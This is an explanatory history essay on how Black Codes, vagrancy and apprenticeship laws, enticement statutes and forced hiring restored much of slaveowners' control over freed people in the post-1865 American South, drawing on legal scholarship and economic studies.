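# Black Codes, Convict Leasing and Peonage: How Control Over Freed People Was Rebuilt Without Ownership

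## What abolition ended and what it left open

After the abolition of slavery in 1865, states and employers in the American South regained control over Black workers through the Black Codes, convict leasing and peonage. The Black Codes were laws that Southern legislatures passed in 1865 and 1866 to govern the work, movement and conduct of freed people. Under convict leasing, states and counties hired out prisoners to private employers, who took custody of them. Peonage forced workers to work off debts they supposedly owed their employers. These legal arrangements gave states and employers some of the powers that slave owners had held, without legal ownership of anyone, and a few of them survived into the 1940s.

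Until 1865, the law of the Southern states recognised chattel slavery, under which an owner could hold a person as property for life and sell, mortgage or bequeath them. Abolition freed about four million people. How much control over them could outlast slavery depends on what owning a person had involved.

### The powers of an owner

Lawyers commonly describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights. Allain (2007), in *The Definition of ‘Slavery’ in General International Law*, draws on the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré, who counted eleven standard incidents of owning a thing, among them the rights to possess it, use it, manage it, take income from it and pass it on. For the slave South, seven powers cover the ground:

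1. Hold: keep the person in service for life, with no right on the slave's side to leave.
2. Command: decide what work the person did, for how long and for whom.
3. Take the product: keep the crop, or the wages when someone else hired the slave.
4. Punish: whip or otherwise hurt the person for disobedience, without going to a court.
5. Recapture: pursue a runaway and bring him or her back, with the help of patrols, sheriffs and federal law.
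6. Transfer: sell, hire out, mortgage, give away or bequeath the person.
7. Claim the children: own any child an enslaved woman bore.

Article 183 of Louisiana's Civil Code of 1825 made the children of an enslaved mother slaves, whether or not she was married, and assigned them to her master (B. H. Roberts Foundation, *Louisiana Legislature places ownership of children born to slaves*).

Allain sets out a different list, which the Secretary-General of the United Nations drew up in 1953 from the Roman law of master and slave. It has six characteristics: the person can be purchased; the master can use their capacity to work without restriction; the master takes the product of that work without commensurate pay; the person can be transferred; the person cannot end the status by their own will; and the status passes to their descendants. The list does not separately include punishment and recapture,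 which owners used to make the status permanent. They should be listed separately in the American case because sheriffs and courts took over much of both after 1865.

The power to recapture people who escaped supported the value of an owner's other rights, and an owner who could no longer seize someone had much less to sell. In *The Slavery of Emancipation* (1996), the law professor Guyora Binder recounts the case of Horace Hawkins, who had escaped from slavery. When Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Law of 1850, which strengthened owners' power to recover runaways, Hawkins concluded that he would be safe only in Canada. He did not want to be confined there, so he bought his freedom papers from his former master through intermediaries, bargaining the price down from $500 to $200.

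An owner could also hold title to people while using hardly any of the powers that came with it. In the 1820s Quaker organisations in North Carolina held about 800 people who were slaves in name only. A Tennessee planter described a family of nineteen who had lived to themselves on their master's land for some twenty years. Binder notes that such people were still at serious risk, because the nominal owner's creditors could seize them. After the war nobody held title any longer, but employers and states set about acquiring the powers that owners had held.

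### The Thirteenth Amendment and the word "servitude"

Congress passed the Thirteenth Amendment in January 1865, and the states ratified it that December. Its first section reads, "Neither slavery nor involuntary servitude, except as a punishment for crime whereof the ..." The exception allowed forced labor as a criminal sentence. The second section gives Congress the power to enforce the first by legislation.

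The amendment bans both slavery and involuntary servitude. Slavery is the status of being property, while involuntary servitude is work for another person under compulsion, by force or by law, whether or not the worker is anyone's property. In the *Slaughter-House Cases* of 1873, the U.S. Supreme Court explained why the drafters needed both terms. Louisiana had given one company a monopoly of slaughterhouses in and around New Orleans, and local butchers argued, among other things, that the monopoly imposed a servitude on them. In rejecting this argument, the Court described the kind of servitude that the amendment did cover.

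The Court wrote that "servitude" has a "larger meaning than slavery" and that the purpose was "to forbid all shades and conditions of African slavery". If the amendment had banned slavery alone, the Court reasoned, a state might have evaded it by binding freed people to long apprenticeships, as Britain did when it abolished slavery in the West Indies, or by reducing them to serfs attached to the plantation. Nobody owns an apprentice or a serf, but a master can still hold them, command them and take what they produce (powers 1 to 3). Southern courts did bind freed children to white employers as apprentices, and the opinion cites the case of an apprentice held under a Maryland law whom Chief Justice Salmon Chase released. The Court added that the amendment would void Mexican peonage or the Chinese coolie system if either developed into slavery on American soil.

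This generous reading was of little immediate use to freed workers in 1873. The passage was commentary in a case about butchers, and it struck down no labour law. In the same judgment, the Court also read the Fourteenth Amendment narrowly, leaving the protection of most civil rights to the states. The passage became useful later, when lawyers needed authority to argue that compelled labour could be unconstitutional even without a slave or an owner.

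The passage did not settle what makes servitude involuntary, including whether the term covers a worker who signs a contract freely, then wants to leave but is forced by law to stay. Binder points to two courts that gave opposite answers. The Supreme Court of Indiana held in 1821 that such service was involuntary because the worker no longer consented. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1897 that the original consent was enough to justify enforcing a contract for personal service. Much of the later litigation over Southern labour contracts centred on the same disagreement.

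### A definition without legal title

International law eventually defined slavery in a way that does not require one person to own another. The League of Nations adopted this definition in a treaty of 25 September 1926. The official text, in the U.S. State Department's *Slavery Convention* (1926), defines slavery as "the status or condition of a person" over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership".

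Allain bases his case for a broad reading on the wording. "Status" refers to slavery that the law recognises, while "condition" refers to slavery in fact. The drafters also referred to the *powers* attaching to ownership, although "the right of ownership" would have been simpler if they had meant only legal slavery. He gives the example of two drug dealers who quarrel over a kilo of heroin. Neither has a legal right to it, but one of them possesses it and can sell it. Someone who buys, confines or sells a human being today likewise exercises the powers of an owner without a legal right to do so.

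This broad reading rests more on the treaty's words than on what the governments that negotiated it hoped to achieve. By Allain's own account, those governments, several of which still used forced labour in their colonies, wanted in essence to end legal slavery. They struck out a phrase about "domestic slavery and similar conditions" and rejected a German proposal that named debt slavery. Courts have nonetheless adopted the broad reading. *Slavery and Its Definition* (Allain and Bales, 2012) cites the High Court of Australia, which applied the definition in 2008 to a case without legal ownership. According to *Slavery Convention*, Allain's note for the United Nations, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took the same view in 2016.

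In 2007 Allain argued that any one of the Secretary-General's six characteristics could amount to slavery. *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery*, issued by the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery in 2012 and also signed by Allain, set a stricter test. It requires possession, meaning control over a person such as one might have over a thing, which significantly deprives that person of liberty for a period with no end in view. Using, selling or profiting from someone is evidence of slavery only so far as it shows this control, and forced labour without it does not count as slavery. The stricter test is more useful for the post-war South because it separates devices that gave an employer physical control of a worker from devices that merely made leaving expensive. Applying either version as law to the 1860s would be an anachronism, but the definition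 can be used to sort the facts of any period.

The United States joined the treaty in 1929. In its reservation, it restated a policy of opposing forced labour "except as a punishment for crime" and declined the clause that limited such labour to public purposes.

### Freeing people and abolishing an institution

Binder, drawing on the history of slavery, distinguishes abolition from manumission, the release of individual slaves. He argues that the Thirteenth Amendment may have achieved little more than manumitting everyone at once. In a phrase he borrows from the Confederate general Robert Richardson, the freed people received "nothing but freedom".

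Binder begins by observing that slave societies generally had a procedure for freeing slaves and profited from it. The hope of freedom gave slaves a reason to cooperate, and the money they paid for it could buy a replacement. John Hartwell Cocke, a planter who favoured sending freed people to Africa, offered every slave on one plantation freedom in return for honesty, fidelity, temperance and $1,400. In twenty years he found three who qualified. Slaves whose owners freed them entered a subordinate position that slave society already had for free Black people, with fewer rights than other free people and little bargaining power. Binder reasons that if this position was part of the institution of slavery, then moving every slave into it could leave no one classed as a slave while the institution survived.

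His main example shows control without ownership decades before the war. An American cutter seized the *Antelope*, a slave ship, off Florida, and the federal government kept the Africans from the ship in Savannah during seven years of litigation over them. Although the government maintained that they had a right to freedom, the federal marshal forced some of them to work on his own plantation, hired others out and pocketed their earnings. John Quincy Adams, then Secretary of State, approved the arrangement until he learned that the marshal meant to work them to death before a court could take them away. Of the 258 who reached Savannah, 116 had died there by May 1826. An epidemic struck the city in those years, so the marshal was not responsible for every death. But he had less financial reason than an owner to keep them alive, because he did not lose a person's market price when that person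 died. On Binder's figures, a forty-year-old enslaved man would fetch about $650 in 1850.

Binder also disputes the belief, common among Northern Republicans, that the right to make contracts would by itself turn slaves into free workers. Slaves already bargained with their owners. W. Hawley, for example, agreed at twenty-four to buy himself for $1,620 over eight years, and did so. Binder argues that slaves lacked bargaining power more than the ability to bargain, and that a contract between a landowner and someone with no alternative can reproduce the relation between master and slave. The historian Michael Les Benedict objected that Binder uses the word "contract" too loosely, because a contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, and no Southern court enforced a slave's bargain with an owner. Binder replied that rights depend on who can enforce or defeat them, and that freedom of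 contract means little if only former masters will hire freed people or if exercising the right brings violence.

Later history supports Benedict's point, since access to federal courts eventually led to several of the labour laws being overturned. But this took more than forty years, and for most of that time Binder's description fits better. Binder also suggests that slavery survives in the institution of race, which is a much larger claim and harder to test. The labour laws support the smaller claim that a country can free every slave and still leave most of an owner's powers within reach of whoever controls land, credit and the courts.

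### The South in 1865

In 1865 former slaveholders, or men allied with them, controlled all three. The amendment gave freed people no land. In January 1865 General William Sherman had set aside a strip of the Atlantic coast for them in plots of up to forty acres, but President Andrew Johnson restored most of it to its former owners by the end of the year. Planters had land but no one bound to work it, and few could pay wages because Confederate money and bonds were worthless. The state governments were nearly bankrupt. They had lost their taxes on slaves, and the war had wrecked railways and public buildings.

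Johnson let the Southern states quickly rebuild their governments through elections in which only white men voted. The new legislatures were full of former Confederate officers and officials; Georgia's chose Alexander Stephens, the Confederacy's former vice-president, for the U.S. Senate. The legislatures' first acts included laws that, as the U.S. Supreme Court later put it, curtailed the rights of Black citizens until "their freedom was of little value". Congress responded by passing the Civil Rights Act of 1866 to enforce the Thirteenth Amendment, and then the Fourteenth Amendment, which Binder describes as a means of anchoring that act in the Constitution.

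### Timeline, 1865 to 1944

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1865 | The states ratify the Thirteenth Amendment. Mississippi and South Carolina pass the first Black Codes. |
| 1866 | Congress passes the Civil Rights Act over Johnson's veto. |
| 1867 | Congress outlaws peonage and places most of the former Confederacy under military government. |
| 1868 | The states ratify the Fourteenth Amendment. Georgia begins to lease convicts. |
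| 1873 | The Supreme Court decides the *Slaughter-House Cases*. |
| 1877 | Federal troops stop protecting the last Republican state governments in the South. |
| 1903 | Federal prosecutors bring peonage cases in Alabama. The state tightens its law against workers who take an advance and leave. |
| 1905 | The Supreme Court upholds the federal peonage law in *Clyatt v. United States*. |
| 1911 | The Court strikes down Alabama's law on advances in *Bailey v. Alabama*. |
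| 1914 | The Court rules against Alabama's system of working off fines for private employers in *United States v. Reynolds*. |
| 1928 | Alabama, the last state to lease convicts, ends the practice. |
| 1942 | The Court strikes down Georgia's law on advances in *Taylor v. Georgia*. |
| 1944 | The Court strikes down Florida's in *Pollock v. Williams*. |

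## The Black Codes: making it a crime to be without an employer

Mississippi passed the first Black Code between 22 and 29 November 1865, in separate acts on apprentices, vagrants, the civil rights of freed people and petty offences. The legislative committee responsible warned that its proposals might "seem rigid and stringent", according to the Mississippi Encyclopedia's *Black Codes*. Every other former Confederate state also passed laws limiting what Black people could do, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington note in *The Mississippi Black Code (1865)*.

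Mississippi's legislators accepted that slavery had ended and allowed freed people to sue, marry one another, own personal property and testify in cases that involved them. But they also made it an offence for a Black adult to have no employment, and they told sheriffs to hire out anyone who could not pay the fine.

### Written proof every January

*Documentary History of Reconstruction* (Fleming, 1906) reprints the Mississippi acts along with much of what Southern officials wrote defending them. The acts required every Black person in the state to have a lawful home or job, and written proof of it, on the second Monday of January each year, starting in 1866.

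The proof could be a labour contract or a licence to do irregular work. Mayors issued the licences in towns. Elsewhere, the local member of the board of police, the county's governing body, issued them. The official who had issued a licence could revoke it at any time "for cause", which the act did not define. A contract for more than a month had to be in writing, and an official or two disinterested white people had to read it to the worker. A worker who left early without good cause forfeited the year's wages.

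The same act barred freed people from renting land outside towns, and few had the money to buy any. Most of those in the countryside therefore could not farm for themselves, and had to work for a landowner under contract or ask a white official for a licence to do odd jobs.

### From arrest to forced labour

Under the vagrancy act, any Black person over eighteen "with no lawful employment or business" on the January date, or at any time after it, was a vagrant. Sheriffs and constables had to report offenders, and a county court could fine an officer who failed to do so up to $100. A justice of the peace, mayor or alderman tried the case without a jury and could impose a fine of up to $50, plus costs, and up to ten days in jail.

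The offender then had five days to pay. After that, the sheriff had to hire the offender out to whoever would pay the fine and costs in return for the shortest period of work. An existing employer had first claim and could recover the money from the worker's wages. The fine went to the county treasury. The offender could appeal within the same five days, but only by posting a bond of $25 to $150, according to the text in Oxford University Press' *Selected Statues from the Mississippi Black Code (1865)*. Few people who lacked $50 for a fine could have found someone to guarantee the bond.

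The vagrancy act mentioned an existing employer because the legislature had defined vagrancy broadly enough to include people with jobs. Vagrants also included people who neglected their work, misspent their earnings or took part in an unlawful assembly. If a magistrate convicted a worker in steady employment, an employer who paid the fine became that worker's creditor.

A tax made it easier still to convict people with jobs. The act required county boards to levy up to $1 a year on every Black person between eighteen and sixty, to support the Black poor. Failure to pay was prima facie evidence of vagrancy, enough to prove the offence unless the accused could rebut it. The sheriff had to arrest the person and "proceed at once to hire" them out. This section did not repeat the five days' grace or mention a hearing.

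The act on petty offences set fines of $10 to $100 for Black people who made "insulting gestures" or "seditious speeches", preached without a licence from an organised church, or committed any other misdemeanour for which the law set no specific penalty. If they did not pay within five days, the sheriff auctioned their labour to a white bidder. The act also applied the old criminal laws for slaves to freed people, except where the legislature had changed the form of trial or punishment.

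### How a $50 fine became months of work

The costs and wages in this example are assumptions for illustration, since the vagrancy act did not fix either. Suppose a magistrate fines a farmhand $50 with $10 in costs, and a month of the farmhand's labour is worth $10 to a planter, on top of food and lodging. A planter who pays the county $60 will want six months of work in return:

($50 + $10) ÷ $10 a month = 6 months

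If the sheriff hired the farmhand out in mid-January, the farmhand would finish his term in mid-July having earned no money. He would then have to find a job or get a licence, because the act applied at any time after the January date and an officer could arrest him again.

The term depended heavily on how much bidders valued the work. At $15 a month it would be four months, and at $6 it would be ten. Competition between planters would shorten it. The act set no maximum, so the term could be much longer if only one planter came forward or if neighbours agreed not to bid against each other.

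Costs could exceed the original debt. Someone who owed the $1 tax and $5 in costs would work for eighteen days at $10 a month, fifteen of them to pay the costs.

### Penalties for Black and white offenders

The section of Mississippi's vagrancy act that singled out Black people without work also covered some white people, and on paper its penalties were heavier for white men. Teaching American History's *Black Codes of Mississippi* lists the maximum as a $50 fine and ten days in jail for a Black offender, and $200 and six months for a white man.

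The two groups were liable for different conduct, however. A white man became a vagrant under this section by joining an unlawful assembly of freed people, by "usually associating" with them "on terms of equality", or by living with a Black woman outside marriage, but not by having no job in January. A separate section covered idle people of either race and carried a maximum penalty of a $100 fine and ten days in jail.

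The rule on unpaid fines mattered more than the difference in maximum penalties. The act allowed the sheriff to hire out only Black offenders who did not pay. A white man who could not pay might go to jail instead.

### South Carolina's licences

South Carolina's code of 21 December 1865 required Black people to get a licence from a district judge to work for themselves as artisans, mechanics or shopkeepers, or in any other business except farming. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *South Carolina's 'Black Code'* gives the annual fees as $100 for a shopkeeper or pedlar and $10 for other trades. At the $10 a month assumed above, a shopkeeper's licence would cost ten months' wages.

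Besides paying for the licence, applicants had to convince the judge of their skill and good moral character, and artisans had to show that they had served an apprenticeship or already practised the trade. The judge could revoke the licence if someone proved that the holder had abused it. This gave one official control over whether a Black blacksmith could work for himself or had to work for someone else.

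South Carolina's vagrancy law reinforced the licences by classing unlicensed pedlars and musicians as vagrants. It also covered people who lacked sufficient means and could work but did not, and those who hunted or fished on other people's land without permission, which had been a way to find food without earning wages. A section reproduced in the National Constitution Center's *Black Codes (1865)* allowed a judge or magistrate to sentence a vagrant to hard labour and hire him to "any owner or lessee of a farm".

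The legislature also discouraged casual work. It called Black workers under contract "servants" and their employers "masters", and it required a written contract for any job lasting a month or more. An employer who avoided this requirement by repeatedly hiring the same person for shorter periods faced a fine of $5 to $50 for each worker. Servants who "voluntarily" worked for only food and clothing did not need a written contract.

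### Virginia's vagrancy law

The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act providing for the punishment of Vagrants*, passed on 15 January 1866, did not mention race and was in some ways milder than Mississippi's act. A justice of the peace could hire out a vagrant for no more than three months, and the wages, after costs, went to the vagrant or his family.

Virginia's Vagrancy Act of 1866 defined vagrants to include people without means who refused to work for the "usual and common wages" of the place, so holding out for better pay could be a crime. Vagrants who ran away from a hirer without sufficient cause had to work an extra month without pay, and a justice could allow the hirer to keep them in a ball and chain while they worked. Encyclopedia Virginia's entry *Vagrancy Act of 1866* traces the definition, almost word for word, to a Pennsylvania law of 1836. None of the earlier laws that Virginia's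 legislators drew on had included the ball and chain.

### The defence of the codes and the reply

Southern officials defended these laws as a response to disorder and economic collapse. Four days before the vagrancy act passed, Governor Benjamin Humphreys told Mississippi's legislature that freed people had deserted productive fields for the towns, where they would survive the winter only on federal rations and plunder. He blamed the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that assisted and supervised former slaves, and asked the legislature to force "the idler and the vagrant" to work.

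Christopher Memminger, the former Confederate Treasury secretary, made a more careful economic argument, which Fleming also prints. If an employer broke a contract, Memminger reasoned, a court could seize his property to compensate the worker, but most freed people had nothing to seize if they broke one. A planter whose workers left at a critical time could lose his entire crop, and planters who expected this would not risk money on planting. Memminger combined this argument with an unsupported claim that Black people were naturally idle, and proposed binding them to their former masters as apprentices.

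The worry about the next crop had some basis in the autumn of 1865. Many freed people refused to sign contracts for the new year because they expected the government to give them land, according to the Constitutional Rights Foundation's *Southern Black Codes*. White Southerners spread a rumour that Black people would rebel when no land appeared at Christmas. John Wallace, a Black politician in Florida, later wrote that any other people in the same circumstances would have passed similar laws. He recalled walking through Tallahassee with a gun but without the licence Florida required. But he also said that some white employers had used the contract laws to deny workers justice.

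In Alabama, at least, the emergency faded quickly. General Wager Swayne, who ran the Freedmen's Bureau there, reported that freed people went "quietly to work" once Christmas had passed without any distribution of land. The governor vetoed several restrictive bills, including one on labour contracts, and said he would sign nothing that treated people in the same circumstances differently. The legislature sustained the vetoes.

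Swayne agreed with the governor that employers needed no special remedy against workers who left. He conceded that suing a freedman for damages was practically useless unless the employer still owed him wages. But he argued that hunger and cold gave people enough reason to work, and that a worker's best protection was being able to quit a bad employer "without having to account to anybody". On this view, a planter could protect his crop by offering terms that made people want to stay.

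Freed people's wandering alarmed Virginia legislators, but Governor Francis Pierpont told the General Assembly in December 1865 that many had left their old plantations because they feared that staying would lead to re-enslavement. He reported that they often worked well for satisfactory wages, which few employers offered, and advised against passing much new legislation. Encyclopedia Virginia notes that others were on the roads looking for relatives whom owners had sold.

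The provisions of the codes are stronger evidence against the official defence than anything their critics wrote. A freedman who rented forty acres and planted cotton would have been neither idle nor a burden on the county, and he would have helped to make up for the lost harvests, but Mississippi forbade it. South Carolina charged Black shopkeepers $100 a year. Memminger's argument might justify some way of holding workers to a contract until the harvest, but it cannot explain why these states obstructed people who wanted to work for themselves. Legislators also had a choice. In January 1866 a committee of North Carolina's legislature, facing many of the same problems, proposed the forced hiring out of Black people only where white people faced the same punishment.

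### Military orders against the codes

The army had not always opposed such rules. In July 1865 the governing body of St Landry Parish in Louisiana ordered every Black person to be in the regular service of a white person or a former owner, and the local military authorities approved.

By January 1866, senior army commanders were intervening against the codes. On 12 January General Ulysses Grant, who commanded the army, ordered officers across the South to protect Black people from prosecution for acts that did not carry the same punishment for white people. That month General Daniel Sickles, the commander in South Carolina, opened all lawful trades to everyone regardless of colour and abolished licence fees that applied only to freed people. He also banned whipping as a punishment for adults and ruled that Black people could be held only to the vagrancy laws that applied to white people.

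Sickles still expected freed people to work. His order required those who lived on a plantation and refused a fair offer of employment there to leave within ten days, but it gave nobody the right to sell their labour.

Fear of the state's vagrancy law continued after the order. In August 1866 a Bureau officer at Abbeville, South Carolina, reported a warning that some freed people and children "would be sold under the Vagrant Act" if no one provided for them. He replied that this would not happen, according to The Legal Genealogist's *South Carolina’s Vagrant Act*.

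On 24 January, General Alfred Terry, the commander in Virginia, went further than Sickles. His *General Order Number Four* forbade anyone to apply the state's new vagrancy act to Black people, even though the act did not mention race. Terry explained that employers in many counties had met and agreed to hold wages far below what they used to pay masters for hired slaves. These agreements made inadequate pay the "usual and common" wage, which the act made it a crime to refuse. He predicted that employers elsewhere would do the same and that the result would be "slavery in all but its name".

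He pointed out that employers could decide what counted as a crime by agreeing on a wage. Removing racial terms from the law could not solve this problem.

### The Civil Rights Act of 1866

Military orders could lapse when the army left, but the Civil Rights Act, which Congress passed on 9 April 1866, was permanent. The act made everyone born in the United States a citizen, except people subject to a foreign power and "Indians not taxed". It gave citizens of every race the same right as white citizens to make contracts, sue, testify, and buy or lease property, and made them subject to the same punishments. It also made it a federal offence for an official to knowingly deny these rights under a state law or custom.

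If officials obeyed this act, they could no longer enforce several of the provisions described above. Mississippi could no longer bar only Black people from leasing farmland or hire out only Black offenders, and South Carolina could no longer require trade licences only from Black people. But Congress had defined the rights of Black citizens by comparison with those of white citizens, so a harsh vagrancy law that applied to everyone, at least in its wording, did not obviously violate the act.

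### Vagrancy laws without racial terms

Virginia already had such a law. In January 1866 the *Richmond Daily Dispatch* answered Terry's criticism by saying the act applied to everyone "without distinction of color", and that its editor had seen white men hired out under the previous law. Other states also used general wording. The Texas Legislature passed *An Act to Define the Offence of Vagrancy* in November 1866, seven months after the Civil Rights Act, and its title did not mention race.

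General wording such as "no visible means of subsistence" could describe a great many poor people of either race, so local constables and justices decided whom to arrest and treat as criminals. Because the statute made no racial distinction, a defendant who claimed discrimination would have to prove it from how officers used the law, and he would have to do so in the same local courts.

Virginia's act stayed in force until 1904. By 1886, its wording had changed so that landowners, including planters, could start a case against someone on their land without waiting for an official. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend and re-enact section twenty of chapter fifty-one* allowed "any person upon whose premises such vagrant may be found" to seek a warrant. It kept the provisions for hiring out vagrants and for using the ball and chain.

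It is unclear how much forced labour resulted from this law, because, according to Encyclopedia Virginia, no one knows how widely it was enforced or whether local officials defied Terry's order in 1866. The law's text shows that a state could remove every mention of race and still keep the legal means to force unemployed people to work. Elsewhere, convict leasing later gave states and counties a steady income from convictions of this kind.

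### Which powers of ownership returned

The codes usually let freed people choose their employer but required many of them to have one. Landowners as a group thus regained much of the power to hold workers (power 1), although each contract or hiring lasted for a limited term.

A person hired out in Mississippi worked under the hirer's command and earned nothing until the labour had covered the fine and costs (powers 2 and 3). South Carolina gave employers command over ordinary contract workers even outside working hours. Farm servants worked from sunrise to sunset and could not leave the premises or receive visitors without the master's permission.

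Punishment and recapture now usually involved a public official (powers 4 and 5). A South Carolina master could take a disobedient servant to a magistrate, who could order a whipping or a fine and send the servant back to work. In Virginia, a justice returned runaway vagrants to their hirers. This limited employers' power, but how much it protected workers depended on the magistrate.

The power to transfer people (power 6) went mainly to the sheriff. He could auction a person's labour for a term, but the Mississippi acts gave the buyer no right to resell, mortgage or bequeath it.

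Mississippi's apprentice act restored part of the claim to children (power 7). Twice a year, officials had to report Black children under eighteen who were orphans or whose parents could not or would not support them. A court then bound the children to work for a master without pay, boys until twenty-one and girls until eighteen. Their former owner had preference if the court considered him or her suitable. The master had to provide food, clothing and medical care, and teach children under fifteen to read and write. He could also beat them within the limits allowed to a parent, and pursue them if they ran away.

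Unlike slavery, an apprenticeship ended at a fixed age and did not pass to the apprentice's children. When a sheriff hired out a mother under a vagrancy act, she earned no wages. This made it easier for a court to find that she could not support her children and to bind them to their former owner under an apprentice act. Parents sued to recover their children, and some children sued for their own freedom.

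## Laws against quitting and against hiring another employer's worker

General Swayne had argued in Alabama that a worker's best protection was being able to quit. Quitting helps only if another employer will hire the worker, and after emancipation many planters were eager to hire. The economist Suresh Naidu, in *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (2010), quotes a survey of letters and articles from the period in which planters complained of "outbidding" and a "scramble" for labour. Slaves could not quit, so former owners had no experience of competing to keep a workforce.

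Southern legislatures made it expensive for workers to leave before the end of the year and made it a crime for other employers to hire them. Several states also taxed recruiters who offered jobs elsewhere.

### Contracts for a whole year

Mississippi's 1865 act classed labour contracts of more than a month as "entire contracts", in the text reproduced by Digital History. Under an entire contract, a worker earns nothing until he has done everything he promised. This was the legal basis for taking a year's wages from a worker who left early without good cause. At the $10 a month assumed earlier, a worker who left at the end of November lost $110, and the employer got eleven months of work for only food and lodging. The penalty grew through the year and was large by the cotton harvest, when a rival planter would have offered the most.

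The next section of the act required officials to arrest workers who left anyway and carry them back to the employer, and it allowed any private person to do the same. The captor earned $5 plus 10 cents a mile, according to The American Yawp's *Mississippi Black Code, 1865*. The employer paid this fee and deducted it from the worker's wages, so someone caught thirty miles away lost $8, most of a month's pay. The worker could appeal, but only after the captor had returned him.

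Workers who quit forfeited their wages, so an employer could keep the product of months of work without paying for it (power 3). They could also be arrested and returned to the employer, which restored the power of recapture (power 5), and they had to pay the cost of their own capture.

Under military rule, much of this legislation went unenforced, but Southern legislatures revived many of the labour statutes after federal troops withdrew in the 1870s. Some later made it a crime to take an advance on wages and leave, the offence at issue in *Bailey v. Alabama*.

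### What employers paid for after slavery

The Freedmen's Bureau also wanted freed people to work under written contracts. In South Carolina, some 8,000 contracts covered nearly 130,000 workers in 1865 and 1866, according to Lowcountry Africana's *South Carolina Freedmen’s Labor Contracts*. Those who worked for wages generally earned $8 to $12 a month and had to supply their own food.

Freedmen's Bureau labour contracts show how employers valued Black labour once they could no longer buy the worker. *Constructing Labor Markets* (Ruef, 2012) compares 1,378 contracts from the Bureau's offices in Washington and Alexandria with about 75,000 slave sales, appraisals and hirings from 1831 to 1865. It estimates how much age, sex and skill affected the price in each market, allowing for differences between years and places.

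A slave buyer paid for a lifetime of work and for any children, while an employer in 1866 paid for about ten months of work. Enslaved women in their teens and twenties had sold for 170% to 300% more than women over forty, but after the war women's wages varied little between adolescence and middle age. Boys under eleven had sold for more than twice as much as men over forty, but as wage workers they earned about 30% as much. Skill mattered more than before, with occupation explaining over 5% of the variation in wages, compared with 0.7% or less of the variation in prices in each of the slave markets. Employers no longer paid for the right to resell a worker or claim her children (powers 6 and 7).

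It is harder to tell whether they paid a fair price for the work. Ruef's averages are $117.55 a year for freed workers and $54.99 for hired slaves, yet he writes that freed workers earned little compared with what owners had charged for hired slaves. Neither figure allows for inflation, and the groups differed. About 22% of the freed workers had a skilled trade, compared with almost none of the hired slaves, and a smaller share of the freed workers were women.

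One couple in Ruef's records, Page and Tena Lomax, agreed in September 1865 to work in Maryland for three months, which could be extended by a year. They left that December. Their employer's son told the Bureau that Tena Lomax was melancholy about being separated from her children. If the couple had signed for a full year in Mississippi, they would have had to convince a local official that the separation was good cause for leaving or lose everything they had earned.

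Federal supervision seems to have affected working conditions more than pay. *The Terms of Freedom* (Li, Nyarko and Sanga, 2023) compared contracts that workers and planters negotiated with and without a Freedmen's Bureau agent present. An agent's presence made a negligible difference to pay, but contracts negotiated with an agent more often promised things like medical care and fixed hours. Agents varied so much that some left workers worse off than they would have been without one.

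### The crime of enticement

Enticement laws punished an employer for hiring a worker who was under contract to someone else. The idea goes back to England's Statute of Labourers of 1351, but by the 1850s enticement was only a minor civil wrong in the American states. After the war, every Southern state except Tennessee made it a crime again. Arkansas's 1905 law, as amended in 1923, fined offenders $25 to $500 and also required them to repay the first employer's advances to the worker and pay any damages.

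In March 1885 an Alabama farm labourer named Dan Ellington left his employer, Ivey, although his contract ran until August, and went straight to work for William Tarpley. Tarpley said he had not known about the contract, but the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that ignorance was no defence.

A contract ordinarily binds only the people who make it, but the enticement laws let a planter enforce a labor contract against every other employer in the state. The planter's claim was similar to that of a stolen horse's owner, who can reclaim it even from a buyer who paid for it in good faith. This strengthened the planter's hold on the worker (power 1) without requiring the worker's arrest.

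The law against enticement also gave planters something to sell, the right to hire their workers. Dan Hutson, a sharecropper in Jefferson County, Arkansas, left two plantation owners in January 1923 for the Delta & Pine Land company, which had solicited him. The company had paid the owners for the right to employ him, but the Arkansas Supreme Court still found it guilty of enticement. The company evidently thought that one employer could buy a worker's remaining time from another. That comes close to an owner's power to transfer (power 6), although Hutson, unlike a slave, had chosen to go.

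Sharecroppers farmed a landowner's land in return for part of the crop, usually under a one-year contract. In 1890 a South Carolina judge explained that a cropper who worked under the landowner's direction was a "servant", so the enticement law covered him too.

The threat of prosecution could be enough, so planters did not have to prosecute often. Naidu found only 17 enticement cases that reached a Southern state's supreme court between 1875 and 1930. After John Bridges, a Black worker in North Carolina, quit in a dispute over wages in 1911, his former employer followed him from job to job, threatening to take each new employer to court. Representative Miller of South Carolina told Congress in the early 1890s that a planter had only to say that a man had contracted for the year, and "no other farmer dares employ the man".

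### How a fine on employers could lower wages

Naidu's economic model shows how these laws could hurt even workers who were not under contract, because the risk of a fine discourages employers from making offers. An employer often cannot tell whether a worker is free to accept. If the worker is already under contract, the current employer matches the offer, and the recruiter is fined without gaining a worker.

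Suppose a planter expects to make $30 from a new hand and thinks that one in four of the people he might approach is under contract. The average maximum fine after Reconstruction was about $127:

Expected gain: 0.75 × $30 = $22.50

Expected fine: 0.25 × $127 = about $32

The planter makes no offer, and the three workers who could have accepted it lose a chance of better pay. If the fine were $50, the expected cost would be $12.50, and he would make the offer. The $30 and the one in four are invented for illustration, and the example assumes that every offender pays the maximum fine. A planter who expected to escape prosecution would be more willing to make an offer.

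Naidu tested the model by looking at what happened when states changed their fines for enticement. These fines suited the test better than vagrancy fines because the defendants were mostly white landlords who could afford to pay. He reasons that for a penniless worker, a $1,000 fine was no worse than a $100 one.

He used a federal survey from the 1930s that asked farmers in Jefferson County about their past moves and jobs. It covered 172 Black men, with some histories reaching back to 1890, and he tested whether sharecroppers, whom the law covered, moved less than other men when the fine rose. To study wages, he compared farm pay in the eleven former Confederate states from the end of Reconstruction to 1930. He then used the 1940 census to test whether Black farm workers who had lived under higher fines gained less from experience.

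According to Naidu's abstract, a $13 (10%) rise in the fine lowered a Black sharecropper's chance of moving by 12%, daily wages by 1 cent (0.1%), and the returns to experience by 0.6% a year. The estimates in the full paper are considerably smaller. They imply that a 10% rise cut the yearly chance of moving, which was 17%, by about half a percentage point, or roughly 3%. The average daily wage was 83 cents, so a 0.1% fall would be less than a tenth of a cent. For experience, the paper reports a coefficient of −0.064 per decade, so the abstract's 0.6% appears to be the loss over ten years.

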